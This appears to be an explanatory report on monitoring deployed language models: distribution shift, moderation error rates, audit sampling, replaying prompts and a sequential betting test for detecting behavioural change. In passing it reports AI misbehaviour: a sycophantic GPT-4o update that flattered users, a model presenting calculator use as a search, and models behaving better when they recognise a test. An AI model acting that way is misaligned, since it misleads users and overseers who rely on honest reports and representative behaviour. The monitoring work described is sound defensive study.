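# Detecting Shifts in Deployed Language Model Outputs and Harms Missing from Moderation Training Data

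## What changes after a language model is deployed

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. After a company deploys the model, or opens it to real users, much of what it writes depends on things the company did not fix in advance. People find new uses for it, events bring up subjects that nobody asked about before, and the developer updates it, sometimes several times a year. These changes shift the model's output distribution, which is how often it produces each kind of response across all its conversations in a given period.

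Many operators also screen conversations for harm with a second, smaller model trained on a fixed set of past examples. After deployment, the language model's outputs can change in ways those examples don't cover. Finding these gaps requires both detecting changes in the outputs and looking for harms missing from the screening model's training data.

### The parts of a deployed system

A moderation model, or guardrail, is a separate classifier that runs alongside a language model and labels users' prompts or the model's responses as harmful or acceptable. It can be far smaller than the model it screens. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the Chinese security company Sangfor with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each conversation, it outputs a verdict, a coarse harm category and a short justification. The version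 in production at the end of March 2026 was trained on about 200,000 records. Sangfor's security staff created most of them to clients' requirements, and the rest came from publicly available safety datasets.

The categories come from a harm taxonomy, the written list of harms that developers train the moderation model to recognise. This list usually follows from a usage policy. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a policy that covers areas such as child safety and election integrity, and classifiers that run during the conversation, each detecting one type of harm. When a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the response or, in a few cases, stop it. The company can also issue a warning or close the account. Human reviewers work alongside the classifiers, but the classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (word fragments),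 and staff could read only a small fraction of them.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers built or tested a system and the data it now meets or produces. Write x for a conversation and y for its true label, harmful or harmless. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines a shift as any change in the joint probability P(x, y), which is how often each kind of conversation occurs together with each label. That probability splits in two ways:

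P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The standard kinds of shift differ in what changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines them for medical prediction models. It does not cover language models, but the definitions apply to them too.

In **covariate shift**, the input distribution P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not, so any given conversation would still get the same label. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year before. A moderation model trained mainly on coding requests and homework would now have to classify conversations unlike most of its training data.

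In **label shift**, the share of harmful cases, P(y), changes while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. Dolin and colleagues give the medical example of flu season, when more patients have flu but the illness looks the same. For a chatbot, tax season might double the share of conversations in which somebody wants help with a fraud, without changing how those requests read.

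**Concept drift** is a change in what "harmful" means. P(y | x) changes, so the same conversation now deserves a different label. For example, OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests for future models (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). A reply that encouraged a lonely user to prefer the chatbot's company to other people's could then fail the standard tests, although the same reply would have passed before.

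Real traffic mixes these changes, and a small dangerous shift can occur while a measure of overall change stays low. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on older entries from Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments, and then compared those entries with ones from 2017. They measured overall change in wording as a distance between the frequencies of short character sequences, with 0 for identical batches. The distance was 0.0775, far below their alarm threshold of 0.30. Meanwhile, the share of comments that attacked people's identity rose by 3.25 percentage points, and toxic comments that the classifier missed rose by 1.23 percentage points as a share of all comments.

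The alarm threshold was probably too high, though. When Xin and colleagues switched to an entirely different dataset, of hate speech collected to be hard for classifiers, the overall measure reached 0.2796 and still did not trigger the alarm. A lower threshold might have caught more, but I expect the problem would remain at any sensible threshold, because identity attacks are a small part of the total and the overall measure is not very sensitive to changes in them.

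Chatbots differ from comment sections because the program that writes half of the text can change. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Offline tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in early usage and feedback, and it began a full rollback the next day. If a moderation model screens the chatbot's responses, an update like this suddenly changes the input distribution P(x), even if users keep asking the same questions.

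Smaller changes can be harder to detect. In an April 2026 engineering post, Anthropic traced complaints about its coding tool, Claude Code, to several changes it had made. One was an instruction to write less, which the company added on 16 April and withdrew on 20 April after it hurt coding quality. Each change affected a different share of traffic on a different schedule. The early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and at first neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced the faults.

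### New form and new content

Shift matters for moderation when it causes the classifier to miss harm, and Ming and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. A known harm can take a new form that the moderation model has not seen, such as a role-play framing. The content can also be new, with ordinary language but a harm that no category in the taxonomy covers. At Sangfor, the new content included requests for help with gambling, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, and misinformation that could lead to physical injury.

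New kinds of harmful content can go undetected because they are written in ordinary language. The moderation model never learned to treat the topic as harmful, and filters for suspicious wording find none. Detectors that flag unusual inputs often miss this content too. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard, which retrains its moderation model when such a detector fires. The detector did not fire on either kind of misinformation, so the system never adapted. It did fire on the gambling requests, so ordinary language does not guarantee that a harm goes undetected.

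Sangfor mostly learns of these gaps from its customers. For instance, a bank noticed gambling requests that the guardrail had let through. The requests are far from the training data in meaning, and novelty scores are meant to use that distance to detect such requests.

How much of this counts as failure depends on whose list of harms is used. Eight openly available guardrails had F1 scores (defined below) between 0 and 27 out of 100 on the territorial-sovereignty test. Some handle Chinese poorly, but developers whose taxonomies lack this category also did not train their guardrails to detect it. The pace at which new threats appear is less open to dispute. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor counted 15 new threat scenarios that its guardrail had to learn, whereas its staff had previously been able to handle three or four a month.

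### Counting the errors

Suppose a moderation model screens 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are truly harmful. The counts here are invented.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

- **Recall** is the share of truly harmful items that the model flags: 80 / 100, or 80%.
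- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it flags: 198 / 9,900, or 2%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful: 80 / 278, or about 29%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is about 42 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Most of the flags are wrong, even with a false-positive rate of 2%, because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. The real prevalence of a harm, the share of all conversations that contain it, can be much lower than the 1% in the table. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At a prevalence of 0.05%, about 2% of the flags from a classifier with the same recall and false-positive rate would be correct.

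Label shift alone also changes these numbers. If the harmful share in the table doubled to 2%, precision would rise to about 45% and F1 to about 58, even though the classifier had not improved. An operator who tracked only F1 could mistake a rise in fraud for an improvement in the classifier.

F1 also doesn't show whether a guardrail's errors are mostly missed harm or false alarms. On gambling requests, Sangfor's guardrail of March 2026 had a recall of 42.58%, a false-positive rate of 17.79% and an F1 of 52.42, so it missed more than half of the harmful items. On role-play, its F1 was 84.12 and its recall was 97.38%, but it also flagged 66.87% of the harmless items. These figures imply that roughly two thirds of the role-play test set was harmful, which raises precision. In traffic where nearly everything is harmless, the same error rates would send reviewers mostly false alarms.

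### Why true labels are scarce

Filling in such a table requires labels that show which conversations are actually harmful. Researchers who work with finished datasets have these labels from the start, but operators mostly don't. Dolin and colleagues describe labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". In the interviews with machine-learning engineers in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), one engineer said the delay was always at least two weeks. Another engineer's organisation hired freelancers who labelled about twenty items a day.

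Low prevalence makes this much worse. At 0.05%, a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 random messages to expect 100 relevant ones, which would take more than 27 years at twenty messages a day. Reading only what the moderation model flags takes far less time, but it does not find the 20 missed conversations in the table, so operators also need a random sample.

An expert's label does not settle every case, because experts can disagree. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations were desirable.

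### What practitioners told NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked people who monitor AI systems what they find hard. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report numbered NIST AI 800-4, drew on three workshops from April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The report puts attendance at over 250, although the figures it gives for the separate workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted what participants said into six categories of monitoring:

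- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are good
- security: whether it withstands attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

Moderation involves several of these categories. Rao and colleagues put drift under functionality, misuse under security, and violations of terms of service under compliance. Participants said that many organisations do not monitor for such violations.

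The complaints about functionality are the most relevant to shift. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. They wanted "deviation thresholds", agreed amounts of change that would trigger a review or a correction, and they lacked good labelled data to check against. One question was "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" The report lists this as a difficulty but gives no method for solving it. Its evidence comes from notes of what people said, so it can identify problems that practitioners recognise but not how common each one is. The literature review also stops at June 2025, before Sangfor's system went into production.

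When a week of traffic looks strange, an operator has to decide whether something has changed, whether any change is a new harm, and whether the moderation model's training data is out of date. The first decision requires a baseline to distinguish a change from ordinary variation. The second requires care because a new fashion among users can look just as unfamiliar as a new harm. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. GPT-4o's sycophancy was a real change, and the remedy was to roll back the language model. Role-play framing at Sangfor involved harms already on the list, but the guardrail still needed new training data.

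## Recording and sampling conversations

An operator needs comparable records of this month's and last month's conversations to tell whether they differ. People can read only a few of the conversations, so the findings also depend on which ones the operator keeps and how it picks the ones to read.

### What to log

For each exchange, a useful log holds at least:

- the prompt and the response, including any response that the operator blocked before the user saw it
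- the version of the language model and of the operator's standing instructions to it
- the version of the moderation model, its raw score and the threshold for a flag
- the action that followed, such as a warning, a block or nothing
- the time, a coded account number, and the probability with which the operator selected the exchange for human review

The version numbers let an operator match a change in the outputs to a change in the system. With a log that held only the model's name, it would be hard to trace a change in outputs to Anthropic's instruction to write less, which was live in Claude Code for four days in April 2026. An operator that lowers its threshold gets more flags from identical traffic, but if it has kept the raw scores, it can recalculate what the old threshold would have flagged.

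The log should also record whether the moderation model ran, since a broken filter and a week without harmful conversations both produce no flags. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a single setting disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors chat with and rate Anthropic's models. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could screen them again afterwards.

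Conversations are also harder to record when a product uses several models, tools and cloud services, because each may keep its own log. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the difficulties of monitoring. If every component records the same conversation number, the entries from each log can be matched and combined.

### Message, conversation or account

Prevalence depends on whether the operator counts messages or conversations. Suppose that every conversation has 20 messages and that 0.05% of messages are harmful. Then 1% of conversations contain harm if each harmful message is in a different conversation, but only 0.05% do if the harmful messages fill whole conversations.

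Single messages are quick to label, but a reply can look harmless until a reviewer reads what the user wrote ten messages earlier. Some harms aren't visible even in a whole conversation. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told reporters that risks from more capable models often emerge over several interactions (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Questions that look ordinary in separate conversations can together amount to preparation for a cyberattack.

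*Magnet* (2026) describes an account-level detector. Experts first break each attack of concern into the capabilities it requires. A language model then reads the assistant's outputs in each session and marks which of these capabilities they demonstrate. The detector adds up the marks across sessions, so reviewers of a flagged account can see how many of the capabilities for a particular attack the user has collected. It can only find attacks that the experts have already broken down, so it helps with known harms split across sessions but much less with harms nobody has thought of. It could also miss an attack spread over several accounts, which Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes as a feature of the most sophisticated misuse.

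The sampling unit also affects the statistics. If an operator draws conversations at random, a user with 100 conversations is 100 times as likely to appear as a user with one. This method works for estimating the share of conversations that contain a harm, but not the share of users involved in it.

Drawing accounts and reading several conversations from each gives a less precise estimate than drawing the same number of conversations at random, because conversations from the same person tend to resemble each other. If reviewers read m conversations per account, and the labels of two conversations from one account have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten conversations per account and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 30,000 conversations give the same precision as about 8,100 independent ones. A reasonable compromise is to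 draw conversations at random and let reviewers consult the account's history as context. The calculations below use conversations as the unit.

### Why flagged items can't show what was missed

Most human review starts from flagged conversations, so it can measure precision but not recall. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, the moderation model flagged 278 and missed 20 harmful ones. If it had missed 720, recall would have been 10% rather than 80%, but reviewers would have read the same 278 conversations.

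Comparing the moderation model with a better classifier helps only in part, because the better classifier also makes mistakes. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation just after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, which may differ from the share of real harm found. If the stronger classifier's flags were all correct but covered only 80% of the real harm, the true recall of self-assessment could be from 62%, if self-assessment found none of the remaining harm, to 82%, if it found all of it.

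An audit sample avoids this problem. The operator draws conversations at random with known probability, whether or not the moderation model flagged them, and trusted reviewers label them. If every conversation is equally likely to be selected and k of the n sampled are harmful, then k/n is an unbiased estimate of prevalence, however badly the moderation model performs. Harms the model misses also appear in the sample, on average in proportion to how common they are.

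### How many conversations to read

Unfortunately, for a rare harm that proportion is tiny. If a harm occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that n random draws all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If a harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, the operator needs to sample about 30,000 conversations at random to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This number is 3 divided by the harm's rate, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded.

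The same calculation gives the "rule of three": if n randomly sampled conversations contain no cases of a harm, the 95% upper bound on its prevalence is about 3/n. For example, if reviewers read 3,000 conversations and find no cases, the harm probably affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. On a service with ten million conversations a day, there could still be almost 10,000 cases daily.

Finding one case is also a long way from measuring how common the harm is. One case in 30,000 draws is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a prevalence anywhere between about 1 in 1.2 million and 1 in 5,400. Estimating prevalence to within a fifth of its true value takes about 96 cases, and so far more reading:

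| True prevalence | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one case | Draws to estimate prevalence within ±20% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 299 | about 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 960,000 |

These numbers hold only if reviewers never make mistakes. If they wrongly label one harmless conversation in a thousand as harmful, 30,000 draws will produce about 30 false cases alongside three real ones, so each positive label needs a second reading. Missed harms are harder to fix. Reviewers who recognise a harm only half the time need twice as many draws to find it. A reviewer who strictly follows a written taxonomy will label a harm outside it as acceptable every time, and then the 3/n bound doesn't apply to that harm. The labelling form should therefore have an option for conversations that seem harmful but fit no category.

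### Reading more of the suspicious ones

An operator can learn more from reading the same number of conversations by sampling suspicious ones more heavily. It divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and samples each at a different rate. To correct for the uneven sampling, it weights each sampled conversation by one divided by its probability of selection, so a conversation with a 1 in 90 chance of selection counts as 90 conversations.

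Suppose an operator has a million conversations and sorts them into strata by the moderation model's score. The highest stratum contains everything the model flagged. The counts are again invented.

| Score | Conversations | Sampled | Weight | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High (flagged) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 80 | 800 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 5 | 450 |
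| Low | 900,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 1 | 450 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | | 86 | 1,700 |

The estimated prevalence is 0.17%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 86 harmful conversations out of 4,000, or 2.15%, which is more than twelve times too high. The table also gives an estimated recall of 800 out of 1,700, or 47%.

That estimate is fragile because a quarter of the estimated harm comes from one harmful conversation that reviewers found among those with low scores. Estimated recall would have been 64% if they had found none there, and 37% if they had found two. The design is also only modestly more precise than simple random sampling, with a standard error for the total of about 500 conversations, compared with about 650 for a simple random sample of 4,000 from all traffic.

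The standard rule for finding the best division of the reading, Neyman allocation, makes each stratum's sample proportional to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the stratum's size, p is its harmful share, and the square root measures how much its labels vary. In this example, the rule assigns about 69% of the reading to low-scoring conversations, although only 1 in 2,000 of them is harmful. An operator should concentrate on high-scoring conversations if it wants training examples of known harms, but it has to read mostly low-scoring ones to find out what it is missing.

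New content may get low scores, which makes it more important to sample low-scoring conversations. Other signals, such as user complaints, can define additional strata and may pick out some of these cases. Every stratum needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for conversations that the operator never samples.

### Correcting the flag rate

Audits are slow, whereas the flag rate is available every day for all the traffic. If an operator knows how often its classifier errs, it can convert that rate into an estimate of prevalence. Let q be the share of conversations that the moderation model flags, π the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Flags come from harmful conversations at rate r and from harmless ones at rate f:

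q = rπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct for imperfect medical tests.

Zhang and colleagues report a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1% for self-assessment. If these are the true error rates and the classifier flags 1.077% of conversations, the estimated prevalence is (1.077 − 1) / (78 − 1), or 0.10%. If the flag rate rises to 1.15%, the estimate becomes 0.195%. The estimated prevalence nearly doubles, but the flag rate rises by only 7% of its earlier value, which would be easy to overlook on a chart of daily flags.

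The rise is so small because most flags are false alarms. At the start, the classifier flags 1.077% of all conversations, but only 0.078% are both flagged and harmful (78% of the 0.10% that are harmful). Precision is about 7%, so a change in the number of harmful conversations has little effect on the total flagged.

It also makes the formula very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate had risen from 1% to 1.073% while the amount of harm stayed the same, the flag rate would have reached the same 1.15%. Reviewers would need to label about 150,000 harmless conversations to measure a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points.

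Fortunately, there is a cheaper check. The share of conversations that are both flagged and truly harmful is the flag rate times precision, and it is also recall times prevalence. Therefore

π = q × precision / r

and reviewers can measure precision from flagged conversations alone. If they read 2,000 of these after the rise, they should find about 264 truly harmful ones if prevalence has nearly doubled, and about 136 if only the false-positive rate has changed.

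Neither formula can check recall. Both work under label shift, when harmful conversations become more or less common but otherwise look the same. A new harm also changes what harmful conversations look like, so the recall measured earlier no longer applies.

Suppose that the known harm stays at 0.10% of conversations and a new harm appears in another 0.50%. The moderation model can't tell the new harm from ordinary traffic, so it flags 1% of it, the same rate as for harmless conversations. The flag rate is then

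(0.78 × 0.10%) + (0.01 × 0.50%) + (0.01 × 99.40%) = 1.077%

This is exactly what it was before, so the first formula still gives a prevalence of 0.10%, although the true prevalence is 0.60% and recall has fallen from 78% to about 14%. If the model flagged the new harm even less often than it flags harmless conversations, the estimate would fall as the harm increased.

Reviewers who read only flagged conversations could not tell that 99% of the new cases went unflagged. Among 2,000 flagged conversations, they would find about nine cases of the new harm and 145 of the old one, raising precision only from 7.2% to 7.7%. A random sample of about 600 conversations from all traffic would have a 95% chance of including at least one case of the new harm, and a sample of a few thousand would give a rough estimate of its prevalence. An operator can use the corrected flag rate to track known harms from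 day to day, but regular audits are needed to check that the recall used in the correction is still accurate.

### Conversations the operator can't keep or read

Auditing samples of conversations intrudes on users' privacy. To find a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, reviewers would read 30,000 conversations, nearly all of them from people who did nothing wrong. Some monitoring tools limit this intrusion by showing staff only summaries of groups above a minimum size, but this can also hide rare harms. Contracts and retention rules further restrict what operators can read.

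Under its older zero-retention agreements, Anthropic does not store prompts or responses after it returns the response, according to its *API and data retention*. It does keep its safety classifier's results, so it can calculate a flag rate for these customers. But it has no random sample of their text with which to check recall, so a new harm can leave the corrected estimate unchanged.

Anthropic requires prompts and responses from six of its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, to be kept for at least 30 days. According to its *Covered Models*, this is because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. The company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even under a zero-retention agreement. Unflagged conversations are normally deleted after the 30 days, so the older records are mainly conversations that the classifiers flagged. If staff identify a new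 harm in June, they can't count how often the classifiers missed it in March unless they drew and labelled a random sample at the time and kept the results.

During the 30 days, no Anthropic staff can read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in some cases, such as after an automated system flags something, through a controlled path that records every access. Most conversations in an audit sample are unflagged, so an audit would need another justification for access.

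Leaving out customers whose text the operator doesn't keep can also bias the figures. If they account for 30% of traffic, an audit of the other 70% gives no direct evidence about them. They are unlikely to be typical, because many organisations that object to retention are banks, healthcare companies and other regulated businesses. If a large bank moved to zero retention, the operator's records would show fewer conversations about finance even though nobody had changed what they asked. To avoid mistaking this for a real shift, the operator can compare only customers whose text it kept in both periods.

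Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) for customers who want its most capable models but can't let it hold their data. The company announced the system in September 2026 and opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). Customers store their prompts and responses in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities. Anthropic did not specify the length of the window in its announcement.

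When the systems detect a possible threat, they create a "Safety Case". *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read the conversations, and neither company uses them to train models or classifiers. OpenAI previewed a system with a similar aim in August 2026.

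EFS can connect conversations that the older zero-retention safeguards screened one at a time. Its human review still starts from flags, though, so customers' reports can help Anthropic estimate precision but not recall. Customers also take on the work of review, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. If EFS flags were right as rarely as those in the 7% example, a security team would have to dismiss about 13 false alarms for every real case.

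Customers hold the text and could draw audit samples themselves, but few would see enough conversations to find a rare harm on their own. If a harm occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, a customer with 5,000 conversations has a 61% chance of having no case, even if it reads every one. But if 100 similar customers each read 300 random conversations and sent Anthropic only the counts, together they would read the 30,000 needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The customers would all have to label by the same rules, and somebody would have to notice that an odd case at one company resembled an odd case at another without seeing either transcript. Even then, Anthropic could not train its classifiers on the customers' conversations. Its staff would have to write new examples from the customers' descriptions or find the same harm in traffic they are allowed to use.

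## Telling a change in the model from a change in its users

Suppose audits find harmful responses in 0.195% of conversations one month and in 0.385% the next. An update may have made the model worse, or users may have started asking about things it had always handled badly. Rolling back the update would fix the problem only in the first case.

### Splitting the harmful rate

To separate these causes, an operator can sort conversations into kinds of prompt, such as coding, homework and companionship. Let wₖ be the share of conversations that are of kind k, and rₖ the share of those in which the model responds harmfully. The overall rate of harmful responses is then

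R = Σₖ wₖ rₖ

The shares describe the users and the rates describe the model. The same sum works for any other type of response, and together these sums describe the whole output distribution.

Take some invented numbers. The model responds harmfully in 2% of companionship chats and 0.1% of everything else. If companionship grows from 5% to 15% of traffic, the overall rate goes from

(0.05 × 2%) + (0.95 × 0.1%) = 0.195%

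to

(0.15 × 2%) + (0.85 × 0.1%) = 0.385%

The rate has almost doubled, although the model responds to each kind of prompt as before. If instead the shares stay fixed and an update doubles the companionship rate to 4%, the overall rate rises to only 0.295%.

Both changes can also happen in the same month:

| | Old prompts (5% companionship) | New prompts (15% companionship) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model (2% harmful on companionship) | 0.195% | 0.385% |
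| New model (4% harmful on companionship) | 0.295% | 0.685% |

From live traffic, the operator can compare only the old model on old prompts with the new model on new prompts, and the rate rose by 0.49 percentage points between them. The new prompts alone would have added 0.19 points and the new model alone 0.10. The other 0.20 points arise because the worse model now handles three times as many companionship chats, and there is no single correct way to divide those points between the change in model and the change in prompts.

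The overall rate can rise even when an update improves the model. If an update halved the companionship rate to 1% while companionship grew to 15% of traffic, the overall rate would rise to 0.235%.

Splitting the traffic also means reviewers have far fewer conversations to read. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need to read about 1,140 companionship chats from each month. If they sampled from all traffic and compared only the overall rates, 0.195% and 0.295%, they would need to read about 38,000 conversations from each month.

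The split fails if the kinds of conversation are too broad. Suppose 90% of companionship chats are casual, with a harmful output rate of 1%, and 10% involve a crisis, with a rate of 11%. The average is 2%. If crises grow to 30% of these chats, the average rises to 4% and the model appears to have gotten worse, even though its rate for each type of chat hasn't changed. A model can also change its users. A more engaging companion attracts more companionship chats, and what people write in the tenth message depends on the nine replies before it.

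### Replaying fixed prompts

A more direct approach is for the operator to repeatedly send the model a fixed list of prompts, called a probe set. Because the prompts stay the same, any change in the answers must come from the model or its setup, which includes standing instructions, search tools and randomness settings.

The operator sends each prompt several times, because most models' outputs are partly random, and scores every answer for the behaviour of interest. It then compares the scores with those from the earlier version. If the scoring method has changed, the operator has to rescore the old answers, because a stricter classifier would make the new version look worse. In the example, replaying the old mix of prompts gives a rate of 0.195% if only the users have changed and 0.295% if only the model has.

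The prompts can come from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the last response from a recent conversation and having a new model write another. The company analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The main aim was to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, but errors in the forecasts also show how to tell a change in the model from a change in its users.

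In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind that account, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues split the forecasting error for GPT-5.4 into two parts, one from changes in users' prompts and one from differences between replay and real use. To measure the first, they had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from the period of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and prompts from its own period, so any difference in the results comes from the prompts. To measure the second, they compared GPT-5.4's replayed answers to its own users' prompts with its live answers.

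The imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the action as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An operator should therefore replay the old model as well as the new one, so that flaws in the replay affect both.

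Operators also have to choose between typical prompts and difficult ones. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Where the real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in only 7. But typical prompts rarely trigger rare behaviours, and OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For the rarest harms, an operator still needs difficult prompts, even though results from them reveal little about how common those harms are in live traffic.

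Real prompts also make a test harder to recognise, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with users. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and almost 100% of traditional evaluations.

### Betting that the model has changed

Answers vary from week to week even if nothing has changed, and frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If an operator runs a separate test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

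Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test that avoids this problem by treating evidence as a gambler's winnings. It works as follows:

1. The operator chooses a behaviour score, a function that rates each answer from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity.
2. It sends a fresh prompt to both the baseline model and the current model, and scores the two answers. Call the scores b and b′.
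3. A small neural network φ, trained on the scores from earlier rounds, converts each score into a number. The number is higher for scores that are more typical of the baseline model. The betting score is S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε), where ε is the tolerance, explained below.
4. The gambler's wealth W starts at 1, and the test multiplies it by S after each prompt.
5. If W reaches 1/α, the test declares a change. Here α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm, so for 5% the wealth must reach 20.
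6. Otherwise, the network trains on the new scores too, and the test moves on to the next prompt.

Suppose ε is zero and φ(b) − φ(b′) is always either 0.2 or −0.2. After a change in the model, the network might bet correctly on 60% of prompts. Wealth then grows by 20% on those prompts and shrinks by 20% on the rest, which gives compound growth of about 2% per prompt. It reaches 20 after roughly 150 prompts.

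If the model has not changed, b and b′ come from the same distribution, so φ(b) − φ(b′) averages zero and S averages 1. The network is fixed before the new answers arrive, so no betting strategy can make the expected wealth grow. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The operator can therefore check the wealth after every prompt and stop at any time, and the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

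The tolerance ε allows for small changes between the two models. It is the largest average difference in φ that the operator will accept for any network the test allows. If the true difference is at most ε, the average of S is at most (1 + ε) / exp(ε), which is never above 1, so the guarantee still holds. However, the tolerance slows detection. In the example, setting ε to 0.01 roughly doubles the number of prompts needed, to about 300. For one strict audit, Richter and colleagues set ε to 0.0038, the estimated difference from changing only a model's sampling settings.

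They tested the method on the open models Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each model to undo its safety training and saved ten checkpoints (versions from different stages of the fine-tuning). The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset, and an automatic classifier scored the answers for toxicity. With ε at zero and up to 2,000 answers per run, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer answers to detect checkpoints that differed more.

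The test for false alarms compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The rate stayed below 5% for all three models. Each model had only 24 runs, so this means at most one false alarm per model, and the mathematical proof is stronger evidence than the experiment.

Ordinary updates are usually subtler than removing a model's safety training. In an experiment closer to normal practice, they trained five versions of Llama 3, each on a different group of everyday tasks, and average toxicity rose. The most toxic version, which had learned to describe code in words, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than one deliberately tuned to refuse less. At low tolerances, the test detected the change in all five versions in every run. An operator therefore can't assume that an update is safe to leave unchecked just because its purpose is unrelated to harm.

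Richter and colleagues note that the test needs a behaviour score and is not designed to find isolated changes, such as a response to a hidden trigger phrase that ordinary prompts never contain. It also needs fresh answers from the baseline model, so the operator has to keep that model running or save a large stock of its answers.

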